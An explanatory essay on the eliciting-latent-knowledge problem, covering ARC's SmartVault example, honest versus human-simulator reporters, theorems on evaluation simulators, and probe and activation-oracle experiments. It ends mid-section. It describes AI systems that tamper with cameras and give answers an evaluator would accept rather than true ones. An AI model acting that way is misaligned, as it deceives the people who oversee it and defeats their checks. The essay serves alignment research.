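# How proposals for eliciting latent knowledge still depend on human judgment

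## The problem of questioning an AI that knows more than we do

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, posed the problem in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper explains the problem through a toy example, then describes a series of training strategies that might solve it and a way each one could fail.

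*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem formally and takes "latent" to mean hidden from whoever asks the questions. The AI may observe the hidden fact directly or may also have to infer it. The paper illustrates direct observation with Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody observed it as a planet until Johann Galle turned a telescope on it in September 1846. An AI with better instruments than its developers would be in roughly Galle's position, able to observe what they could not. An AI can also know more than its developers from the same data. A drone may stream its laser range readings to an operator who can't interpret them, while the drone's own model has a good estimate of how far away each object is. In both cases, the feedback developers give in training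 can depend only on what they themselves observe.

### The SmartVault

The toy example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. It is too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The core of the AI is a model called the predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted video would rate well.

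Many plans are too complex for a person to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the video. But a plan can produce a good video either by protecting the diamond or by interfering with the camera. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account from Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. It stresses that the thief has not outwitted the AI. Training rewarded plans whose videos looked good, and this plan's video looks good, so even an AI that could easily stop the thief would have no incentive to do it.

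Christiano and colleagues favor the obvious response, adding more cameras, but do not want safety to rest on them, partly because owners would then be adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from their own security system. Even a guard who walks into the vault and writes a report is one more sensor that the AI could compromise, in the worst case by incapacitating the guard and writing the report itself.

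To forecast the footage correctly after someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, because the footage no longer depends on the room in the normal way. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore proposes attaching a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human language. The owner asks the reporter whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without learning how the theft would have worked.

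This is why ELK was meant to succeed where human evaluation fails. When people rate outcomes, their ratings can be no better than what they can work out from the evidence they see. A stronger search makes this worse because it finds more plans that people can't judge from that evidence. A working reporter would draw on the predictor's understanding, which grows with the AI, so people would need to understand only the question and the answer. The questions can also be mundane. ARC limits itself to narrow elicitation, meaning questions that already make sense to people and have an unambiguous answer. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this is enough, because people whom AI systems keep safe can leave the harder questions to their future selves.

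### Two reporters and a stolen diamond

Training might not produce a reporter that works as intended. To show how it could fail, Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately simple model of the predictor, in which it reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. It gives a probability for each value of a variable, given the values of the variables that point to it. In inference, a reasoner fixes the variables it has observed and computes how probable each value of the other variables is.

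The predictor's network has one variable for the action sequence, one for each of the two parts of the video, and many hidden variables in between, which might represent anything from the diamond's presence in the room to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video and infers the rest, including the second part. The people who label the training data reason with a different network. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the hidden variables in their own network, and use the relevant ones to answer questions.

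In the kind of theft ARC worries about, the vault carries out a sequence of actions that nobody can follow and that, among other effects, freezes the camera image for a few seconds. In that time a robber takes the diamond, leaves a glass copy on the pedestal and escapes. The video shows a stone on the pedestal throughout.

Suppose, following an illustration from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), that the predictor has a variable for each position in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. People have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". ARC hopes for a reporter called the direct translator. It goes through the predictor's position variables, finds diamond at coordinates inside the robber's pack and glass at those of the pedestal, and sets the human variable to "inside a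 robber's pack". Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, it answers no. It doesn't need the predicted video, because the variables it reads are causally upstream of the observations, as ARC's *ELK prize results* puts it.

The other reporter, the human simulator, takes from the predictor only the first part of the video, the action sequence and the predicted second part. It then makes the inference a person would make. In an invented example, people give a 95% chance, before seeing the second part, that the diamond stays put, 4.9% that a thief takes it and leaves the pedestal empty, and 0.1% that a thief replaces it with a perfect copy. The second part shows a stone on the pedestal. This rules out the empty pedestal and fits the other two possibilities equally well, so the probability that the diamond is safe rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.001), or about 99.9%, and the human simulator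 reports that it is safe.

That calculation is correct given the human model and the human evidence, but it never uses the predictor's position variables. Christiano and colleagues write that the direct translator fills in the human variables with what a person *should* believe, while the human simulator fills them in with what a person *would* believe after seeing the video and the actions.

ARC also compares such a theft with a second world in which the diamond is safe and the video is identical. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator has to say yes in both worlds, unless people can tell them apart from the action sequence. The direct translator says no in the world with the theft and yes in the other. An owner gains nothing from the human simulator, because its answers about a plan look good exactly when the plan's video would have fooled people anyway. The two reporters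 agree on footage where people can tell what happened, so correct labels do not separate them.

Friedl and colleagues replace "human simulator" with a more general term, "evaluation simulator", for an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would mark correct, whether the evaluator is a person or another program. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training models under oversight of varying fidelity, still introduces ELK with the original pair of terms.

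Christiano and colleagues expect real neural networks to mix heuristics, special-purpose models and internal learning rather than work as tidy Bayes nets. They argue that a predictor could still do at least some of its reasoning with a Bayes net, and that there is little reason to trust a method on a messy system if it fails on this simple one. That seems right, but it only supports using the Bayes net to reject strategies, which is how ARC uses it.

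### Builder and breaker

The theft example above is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A builder proposes a training strategy. Here, the strategy is to train the reporter on scenes simple enough that people are sure of the answers, and hope that it stays honest on the rest. A breaker responds with a test case, a possible world in which the strategy might fail. In this one, the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the training should find in that world (the direct translator), and the breaker describes a bad one it could find instead (the human simulator). The builder can then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's world is inconsistent. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new world; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

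One plausible failure is enough to defeat a strategy, so the breaker does not have to show that the world is likely. In its contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommends that breakers look for worlds where "you get what you train for", meaning that the model picks its answers to minimize whatever loss the builder wrote down. The bad answer must be unambiguously wrong, and the model must know that it is wrong, which ARC judges by a list of informal signs. A case where a robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs meets this standard, but one where someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could disagree about whether that was a robbery.

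Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case because they fear that one which works on AI of about human ability may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. Christiano's essay *My research methodology* describes the broader aim of finding training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with the AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. Focusing on the worst case also has a practical advantage, since a team can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

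The drawback is that a counterexample is little evidence of how often a strategy would fail on systems people actually build. ARC concedes that its bad cases may never come up in practice, and Astral Codex Ten warns readers that many of the objections will seem speculative or bizarre. A worst-case solution may not exist, either; Christiano put the chance that one does at perhaps 50%. When ARC opened the game to the public in early 2022, it received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32. It published a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

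A solution must also require little computation beyond that of the "unaligned benchmark", which is the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) term for the AI that someone would train with no concern for honest answers. The finished system should also run about as fast as the benchmark and do its original job about as well. ARC sets these limits because of competition. If AI systems that pick incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective and the honest version needs far more computation, somebody will deploy the unaligned one. One commenter on ARC's announcement supposes that training the reporter takes about 10% as much computation as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's computation would then bring the extra to 20%, which is tolerable, whereas forcing the predictor itself to use human concepts could take away the ideas that make it efficient.

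ARC expects that people could eventually understand the facts the predictor relies on, given enough time or enough help from AI assistants. With an unlimited budget, then, people might solve the SmartVault problem by studying until their own evaluations were good enough. ELK is a separate problem only because that study takes too long or costs too much.

### Four places where people come back in

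ELK was supposed to get around the limits of human judgment, yet the setup just described leaves at least four openings for it.

These proposals depend on human judgment partly for their training labels. Someone has to mark the reporter's training answers right or wrong, and that person, like the owner, can see only what the camera shows.

Another difficulty is that people ask questions using their own concepts. "Diamond" and "pedestal" are variables in the human network, but the predictor may have nothing that corresponds to them. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch. When it happens, the reporter has to answer in terms that the predictor doesn't use.

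People also have to choose between reporters. When the direct translator and the human simulator fit the same labels, training needs another way to favor one of them, and whoever designs it must judge which features of a reporter's inner workings are associated with honesty. Interpretability research, in which researchers try to read a network's computations directly, does not remove this choice. Christiano and colleagues ask how they decide which of several interpretations is correct.

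Finally, people have to judge whether a strategy has worked. ARC has no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something and does not expect one before the problem is solved. Until then, it writes, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". ARC finds this unsatisfying but tolerable, because the strategies so far fail so plainly that nobody needs to argue about what the model knew. Relying on human judgment would become harder as strategies improved. If a reporter were wrong only in subtle cases, its judges would face the same difficulty the owner of the vault had at the start.

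## Training on cases a human can check

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only scenes that people understand, and Christiano and colleagues begin with this as their baseline strategy. A weak AI operates the SmartVault with plans simple enough that people can tell what happened from the video and the action sequence. It sometimes tampers with a camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. People ask questions about these scenes and mark the reporter's answers, and training adjusts the reporter until it scores well. The builders hope it will also answer honestly when a stronger AI produces scenes that nobody can follow.

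This hope has some basis because the predictor already has an understanding of the scene, and translating that understanding might be the most natural way to answer questions. A reporter that learns to translate in easy scenes could do the same in hard ones.

The hope still depends on an assumption about what training tends to find. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then answers every question with "banana" would also fit labels collected in 2021. Christiano and colleagues set such reporters aside because an ordinary regularizer, a training penalty that favors some models over others that fit the labels equally well, should remove a pointless extra rule. But the human simulator has no extra rule, because it follows one procedure throughout, and that procedure accurately describes how the labels came about.

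### A tie, and what breaks it

Training compares reporters by their loss, a penalty for answers that the evaluator marks wrong. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every scene that people understand correctly, so they have the same loss there. Adding more scenes of this kind does not distinguish them, and neither does testing on similar scenes held back from training, the usual check on whether a model has learned the right thing. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter would be found by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its loss, and they consider that enough reason to reject the strategy.

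Labeling mistakes break the tie in favor of the human simulator only when they follow from how people see the scenes. Suppose people regularly mistake a reflection of the diamond for the diamond itself. The human simulator makes the same mistake and matches the label, while the direct translator gives the true answer and is penalized for it. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, lower both reporters' scores equally because neither can predict them.

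A built-in preference for the direct translator could make up for some of these mistakes. In an invented example, people label 10,000 scenes, and a reporter's loss is the number of labels it contradicts. If the preference is equivalent to adding 30 to the human simulator's loss, training picks the simulator only when it contradicts at least 31 fewer labels than the translator.

| Predictable errors among 10,000 labels | Direct translator's loss | Human simulator's loss with handicap | Reporter that training picks |
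|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | Direct translator |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | Direct translator |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | Human simulator |

With 40 predictable errors, training picks the wrong reporter even though 99.6% of the labels are right. Another 100 random errors would add 100 to each reporter's error count, so training would still pick the wrong one.

Collecting more data doesn't help if people keep making mistakes at the same rate. At 20 errors per 10,000 scenes, a set of 100,000 scenes contains 200 errors, which outweigh a preference worth 30 labels. Christiano and colleagues note that the "margin of error" grows when a reporter can learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, they write, training can clearly tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. This standard is cautious, since it allows less than one expected error in the whole set. They also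 warn that the honest reporter may need a lot of data, because ELK is hardest when that reporter is complex compared with the predictor.

A more capable model is also more likely to predict the errors. Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was tentatively optimistic about handling this problem in the machine learning of his time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI. He argued that the best possible model of the labels always includes the person who gives them. In the example above, suppose a weak model can predict only 15 of the 40 errors in the labels. The human simulator then gains 15 labels, which is too few to overcome the preference of 30 for the honest reporter. A stronger model might predict all 40, and the same labels that trained an honest reporter on the weak model would then train a human simulator on the strong one.

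### Cleaner labels

Christiano and colleagues think people can reduce or tolerate label errors in several ways. In one, the training procedure generates an alternative to the reporter's answer and penalizes the reporter only if a person is confident that the alternative is better. The human simulator then no longer scores better for matching a person's arbitrary choices, such as wording. But the labels also become less informative. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying put and it did stay, a person can't say confidently that 90% would have been a better answer. Christiano and colleagues expect to get around this by training the predictor differently.

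An AI critic could also point out how a label might be wrong. The labeler would then often decline to judge, which removes some scenes from the training data but does no other harm if enough clear ones remain. Getting a billion labels without a single mistake requires an error rate of about one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues consider achievable with enough care. To avoid taking that much care with every label, they suggest finding the few that matter most. If adding a handful of labels turns an honest reporter into a human simulator, those labels have an unusually large influence on how the reporter answers in confusing scenes. An algorithm could trace that influence so that people can recheck or discard those labels.

 

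The two reporters fit even perfect labels equally well, so Christiano and colleagues treat data quality as a secondary problem. They first want a training method that prefers the honest reporter when the labels are perfect. Such a method would still work if the labels contained a small number of mistakes, and only once it existed could anyone work out how careful the labelers have to be.

### The scenes that no label covers

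The baseline strategy does not account for thefts like the one where the robber leaves a glass copy behind. If that theft slipped into the training set, people would label the diamond safe, adding one more predictable error that favors the human simulator. Throwing out scenes where people feel unsure would not remove this one, because they would feel sure the diamond was safe.

The strategy therefore depends on the weak AI being unable to carry out such a theft, because people can trust a training scene only if they can trust the system that produced it. That assumption seems reasonable for a system clearly less capable than people are, but it also means that the training set contains no undetectable tampering, so either reporter can score perfectly on it.

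In deployment, the vault searches through far more sophisticated plans than in training. Suppose one plan in 100,000 hides a theft perfectly. A weak AI that tries a few hundred plans will probably find none of these, while a search through a million will find about ten. If the reporter is a human simulator, it approves all ten, and the owner could not have predicted this from its training record.

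### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues turn this informal argument into theorems. They describe the AI's environment with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with added decision nodes, which stand for the agent's choices, and utility nodes, which stand for its rewards. Arrows into a decision node come from the variables the agent can observe when it decides, and all other variables are latent for the agent.

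Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements but isn't measured directly. The developers see the same reports, so they can reward a correct answer about the temperature. They cannot directly reward a correct answer about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node.

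The diagram can also represent changed circumstances. Say the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check the AI's answers against another station. An agent that handles this well stops repeating the gauge's reading and works out the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it chooses the best available policy under every such change. For training, they require this only in the circumstances that training covers.

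They then distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, given what it observes. An agent that puts sunshine at 60%, rain at 20% and fog at 20% is honest if it says the sun is shining, even if it is raining.

A football referee can be honest and still be wrong in two ways. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and follows them on an occasion when they are mistaken. Nobody in that position could have done better. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, and so rules out a valid goal despite having the right information.

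Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers coincide. The agent must observe enough to determine the answer, which rules out the trusting referee's mistake, and it must be capable enough, which rules out the suspicious referee's mistake. The proof uses an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about an agent's regret, the expected reward it loses by not choosing the best policy. If the regret is at most δ under every change of circumstances, the probabilities in the agent's model of the world are off by at most some constant times δ. When the observations determine the answer, the true answer has probability 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 minus that error. If the error is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess. For example, if the constant were 20 and δ were 0.01, the agent would give the true answer a probability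 of at least 80%.

The requirement that observations settle the question is strict. Friedl and colleagues prove that it is met exactly when the observations make one answer certain, so the theorem does not cover a predictor that is 90% sure of a theft. Rewarding true answers would still encourage honesty in that case, just as a referee whose every call is checked by an infallible video review does best by making the call that seems most likely to be right. But developers have no infallible way to check answers to the questions they most want to ask.

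Forecasting has a similar limit. Under some scoring rules, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probabilities they believe, but someone has to know the outcome to compute the score. Certain auctions get bidders to reveal what an object is worth to them. This works only because the winner receives the object. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK requires honest answers even where no reward follows.

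### What happens when the evaluator is fallible

An agent trained to judge whether code is correct could instead learn to predict what a human would say about it. A human engineer labels snippets of code for training, and every label is right. The developers also want the agent to judge adversarial code, with bugs so subtle that the engineer would miss them. An agent that predicts whether the code is correct and one that predicts the engineer's verdict both do perfectly in training, but they give different answers on the adversarial code. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator.

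The diagram also has a node for the evaluator, and the agent gets its reward when its answer matches the evaluator's. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, in some situation that occurs in training, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. For example, an engineer who nearly always misses one kind of bug makes a learnable mistake, because the wrong label is the likelier one for that bug. Missing one bug in ten at random is not a learnable mistake, because the correct label is still likelier.

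According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This is because the agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator, so the best policy gives the evaluator's likely answer even when it differs from the truth.

This is stricter than the example with 10,000 scenes, where 20 predictable errors did not rule out the translator. The theorem counts a model as robustly capable only if it earns the highest possible reward, and a translator that contradicts 20 labels does not. Real training stops short of a perfect score and may favor some solutions over others, so a few predictable errors need not rule out the translator in practice. The theorem is better read as describing where stronger optimization leads.

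Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a goal that rewards the answer most probably true with a goal that rewards whatever the evaluator would say. The same policies are best for both goals in training, but the evaluator errs in some situation outside it, where the best policy for one goal scores badly on the other. An agent that pursues the evaluator's approval therefore performs perfectly in training and gives wrong answers later.

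### How much the theorems rule out

Theorem 5.2 relies heavily on the condition of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training could produce either one. It follows almost immediately that training may produce the simulator. The theorem adds that even perfect feedback cannot rule out the simulator. The paper's abstract describes the finding more broadly, as showing that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior produces an honest agent with certainty, but the theorem requires the indifference condition.

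The theorem also doesn't give the probability that a strategy will fail to produce an honest agent, which somebody deciding whether to deploy a system would want to know. The theorem would hold even for a strategy that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000, as long as the developers could not rule out the remaining case. Under a worst-case method like ARC's, that one case is enough to reject the strategy.

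If chance determines whether training produces a human simulator, developers could train more than one reporter. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would train a varied set of reporters and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later is probably doing something like simulating a person, so an alarm that a person would not have raised deserves attention. If each of five reporters independently has a 50% chance of being a human simulator, the chance that all five are simulators is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But the reporters share a predictor and perhaps also labels, so whatever pushes one toward simulation may push the others too, and in the worst case the chance stays at 50%.

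Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The ontology mismatch in the vault shows that real systems may not satisfy this assumption. The assumption strengthens the negative result, since training can produce a simulator even when translating between concepts is not difficult. But it weakens Theorem 4.1, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

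Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 are also restricted to tasks in which the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. A reporter that answers questions about recorded scenes meets this condition, but one whose answers decide which plan the vault carries out does not.

Several kinds of strategy fall outside Theorem 5.2:

- Strategies that give developers good reason to expect the honest agent, for instance through a regularizer that penalizes the simulator. These are not indifferent.
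- Strategies that use the network's internal computation as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback as a direction for future work.
- Strategies with an evaluator who would make no mistakes in any situation, inside or outside training. Debate and AI assistance for evaluators try to get closer to this.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and then asking it in deployment to answer for an "ideal" evaluator. The hope is that the model has some latent notion of what better oversight would reward. But no training labels come from the ideal evaluator, so the labels fit both a model that extrapolates beyond the evaluators it has seen to the truth and one that answers as the best of those evaluators would. The theorem applies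 to this strategy too, unless developers have separate evidence about how models extrapolate in such cases.

### Language models that err for Bob

Indifference between the possible reporters depends on what developers know, so experiments could reduce it. If training on easy cases reliably led to honest answers on hard ones, developers would have reason to expect training to produce the honest reporter.

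In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The errors were meant to be somewhat plausible. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. They made 12 such datasets and fine-tuned eight models on each, for a total of 96 "quirky" models.

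They then trained probes on the models' activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A probe is a small classifier, here a linear one, that uses those numbers to score how likely a statement is to be true. In the most demanding test, they trained the probe only on Alice's easy examples, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and tested it on Bob's hard examples, the hardest quarter, where the model's own output was unreliable.

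Mallen and colleagues note that the probe could learn from the training labels to find either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. These are the same in Alice's contexts, just as the two reporters agree in ARC's training scenes, but they differ in Bob's contexts.

AUROC measures the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained with Bob's labels in his contexts. The share of the truth gap between them that a probe recovers is (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor). On the hard questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87, the floor 0.53 and the best probing method 0.79. That method recovered 75% of the gap, compared with 89% when the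 questions were no harder than those used in training.

This is good evidence that the baseline strategy can work. The probes were trained without any examples involving Bob, yet they mostly tracked the truth where the model's output did not. Recovery was also higher for more capable base models. But it varied across tasks, from about 40% on a set of science questions to 92% on two other datasets, excluding two where the floor and ceiling were too close for the percentage to mean much.

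The result also depended on which layer the researchers probed. Probes on the middle layers tended to find the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose performance above chance was at least 95% of the best layer's. Applying this rule requires only data from the training context, but they adopted it because middle layers had generalized better, which they could see only because they had correct labels for Bob's cases.

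They had those labels because the hard questions were still within human knowledge. They explain that nobody can measure progress on questions that human experts struggle with, because there is nothing to compare the answers with. In the addition task, a question is harder when the smaller of the two numbers is larger, but any calculator can check the answer. The experiment shows that probes can generalize from easy questions to harder ones that people can still check. ELK needs probes that also generalize to questions nobody can check, and the experiment does not show whether they do.

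Bob also differs from the human simulator. The wrong answers in this experiment come from a rule that fine-tuning attached to Bob's name. A human simulator would draw on a detailed model of what people believe when they look at evidence, which a strong predictor may have learned even without this fine-tuning. A probe that avoids Bob's rule might still report what people would believe.

### Activation oracles

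In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These models are closer to ARC's reporter than a probe, which gives a single score.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three parts of the usual training recipe: a dataset of conversations about activations, a set of yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle sees the activations from a stretch of text and predicts the words before or after it. The last task needs no human judgment because the text supplies the correct answer. It is like training a reporter to say what the camera recorded, which the owner could always check. For questions about anything the text doesn't show, the oracle depends on answers that somebody already knows.

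Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on cases far from their training data. One test used a model fine-tuned to play *Taboo*, a game in which it has to lead the user to a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the word, "tree", from the model's activations. According to MATS, a research training program in AI safety, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals on all four of the main tasks, and were the best method overall on three. The team also reports in its summary of *Activation Oracles* that the oracles uncovered misaligned goals in fine-tuned models without being trained to do so.

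These results go further than the quirky models in one respect, since an oracle can answer a question its builders did not anticipate. The *Taboo* test shows that an oracle can bring out information a model withholds. But people had chosen the secret and could look it up, so the test doesn't show how an oracle would handle a fact its trainers could not have known.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a problem it calls the text-inversion confound. An activation carries a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from that alone, yet score as well as an oracle that reads the model's knowledge. An oracle that reconstructs the text and answers as any reader would is much like ELK's human simulator, with the text in place of the video.

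As a partial remedy for the recipe's problems, *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes changes including a better set of conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, and training data that the model itself generated. To find out which kind of oracle training has produced, researchers need questions where the text suggests one answer and the model's knowledge suggests another, and they need to know which answer is right.

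### Where truth probes fail

Later tests of probes show the same need. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes generalized reasonably well from limited supervision, which the paper presents as promising for ELK. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a wider range of cases in the language model Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four and scored above 0.95 on its own type.

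The probes failed on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. This is the most relevant failure for ELK because a sycophantic answer, like a human simulator's, follows what a person believes. The probes also missed a kind of lying that the paper calls "expectation-inverted". A probe trained on that kind of lying scored almost perfectly in training but about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

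The failure occurred even though the network contained the necessary information, since a probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found that probes carried over between sycophancy and the five truth types much better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in chat models. The training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to separate sycophancy from the other kinds of untruth. If so, a probe that people check on one version of a model may stop working after more training.

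*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) isolates the cause by studying probes fit only in contexts where the model complies with what it has been told to answer. There, a probe that tracks the truth fits the data exactly as well as one that tracks the prescribed answer, so checking a probe on more examples from the same contexts cannot show which of the two it tracks. ARC's two reporters are tied in the same way, but this case is small enough to verify.

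The main model studied in *The Truth Was Never Gone* still contained the information. A probe fitted on a mixture of contexts recovered the true answer from the model's final layer with an AUROC of 1.000. The paper leaves other tasks for future work, along with a comparison in which both probes get equally large training sets. The successful probe needed labeled examples in which the truth and the prescribed answer differ, which the researchers could supply because they knew the truth in every context. The owner of the vault would need scenes where the truth differs from what people believe, and would have to label them correctly.

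## Enlarging the set of cases a human can check

Training would penalize a human simulator if the training set included correctly labeled scenes that people misjudge from the video. To label those scenes, someone would have to know what happened without relying on the video. Christiano and colleagues try to get such labels by having a person do the tampering and label the result, by having AI assistants teach people what they are missing, and by searching for the beliefs with which people would best predict the video. They conclude that all three approaches fall short in the worst case, even if the assistants and the search work as hoped.

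### A burglar who labels the footage

In the simplest of these strategies, a trusted person operates the vault by hand and tries to fool other people watching. The operator, who knows the plan's purpose, then answers the questions about the scene. If a person can carry out the glass-copy theft, the training set can include it with the correct label, even though every observer believes the diamond is safe.

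The operator has an advantage even over an equally clever observer because the operator knows which idea was used. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera has 100 numbered software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of 7, 9 and 42 and builds the plan around 9. The observer studies the same actions with 12, 17 and 90 in mind, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody touched the camera. In general, an operator could have used far too many ideas for an observer to check them all. Similarly, someone who encrypts a message knows what it says, but an identical person who sees only the encrypted text could take exponentially long to recover it.

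A reporter that simulates the observer now contradicts some labels, but one that simulates a more thorough person may not. In an invented example, operators stage 1,000 thefts and observers miss 200 of them. The predictor also misses 10 of those 200. A reporter that simulates the observer contradicts 200 labels, while the direct translator contradicts 10, because it can report only the thefts the predictor detected.

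Now take a reporter that reasons from the predicted video as well as it can, using only concepts and facts that people have. It checks for all 100 vulnerabilities, including vulnerability 9, so it too contradicts 10 labels. If the predictor correctly forecast what the hacked camera would show, it must have been able to identify the vulnerability, and an equally capable search through human ideas would have found it too.

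The two reporters then do equally well in training again. Their answers differ only when the vault's AI finds an attack beyond human knowledge. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that uses an undiscovered property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous. A human operator could hit on this attack only by accident and would be as surprised by it as the observer, so the operator's labels can't teach a reporter to recognize it. Recruiting many operators with different expertise pools what people know but doesn't add to it.

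### Assistants that extend human knowledge

If people lack the relevant facts, AI systems could help them learn those facts. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment, and ask what would happen if AI automated much of it.

The assistants might come from one of several existing proposals. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI helpers, and the results are then used to train a better helper. In recursive reward modeling, AI systems trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next, more capable system. All of them rely on breaking a task down until people can judge the smallest pieces directly.

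AI assistants that help a human check cases might be dangerous, but Paul Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they are honest and do their best. Christiano had already spent time on the obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thinks the most severe are those that remain even under this assumption.

With the assistants' help, an operator could learn about the transistors, stage the attack and label it. A reporter restricted to what people knew beforehand would get those labels wrong. How many more cases people can label this way depends on how much the assistants can teach them and what resources that takes.

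The predictor learned through gradient descent, which keeps any adjustment that improves the predictions, whether or not anyone understands it, while people doing science accept only changes they understand. For any given kind of knowledge, either process could take less effort. Christiano and colleagues use AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a comparison. A more powerful successor might be much easier to train than a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Biologists could then end up with networks that make excellent predictions but understand little about protein folding themselves.

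The gap matters because a solution to ELK may use only a little more computation than the AI it is meant to make honest. Suppose that training the predictor took 100 units of computation, that it learned 100 regularities about the vault, and that developers can use another 10 units to make it honest. With those 10 units, the assistants explain 60 of the regularities, but explaining all 100 would take 5,000. Operators can stage and label thefts that exploit the 60, so a reporter that simulates a person who knows those 60 makes no avoidable mistakes in training. If a later theft depends on one of the other 40, this reporter approves it.

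This argument rests on plausibility, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. A builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn with similar resources. They don't see how anyone would show this, or how to refute a breaker who always answers "no" when asked whether people could have discovered a particular regularity. The breaker has the easier job, since one kind of knowledge that is easy to learn but hard to explain is enough for a counterexample.

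The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that when debate or amplification cannot keep up, the result may be a less capable system rather than one that tampers with its sensors. Its owner would have a safe vault that protects the diamond less well than a rival's. ARC warns that a large enough handicap could still be catastrophic without coordination to stop others from deploying the stronger, less honest version.

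### Searching for the beliefs that predict best

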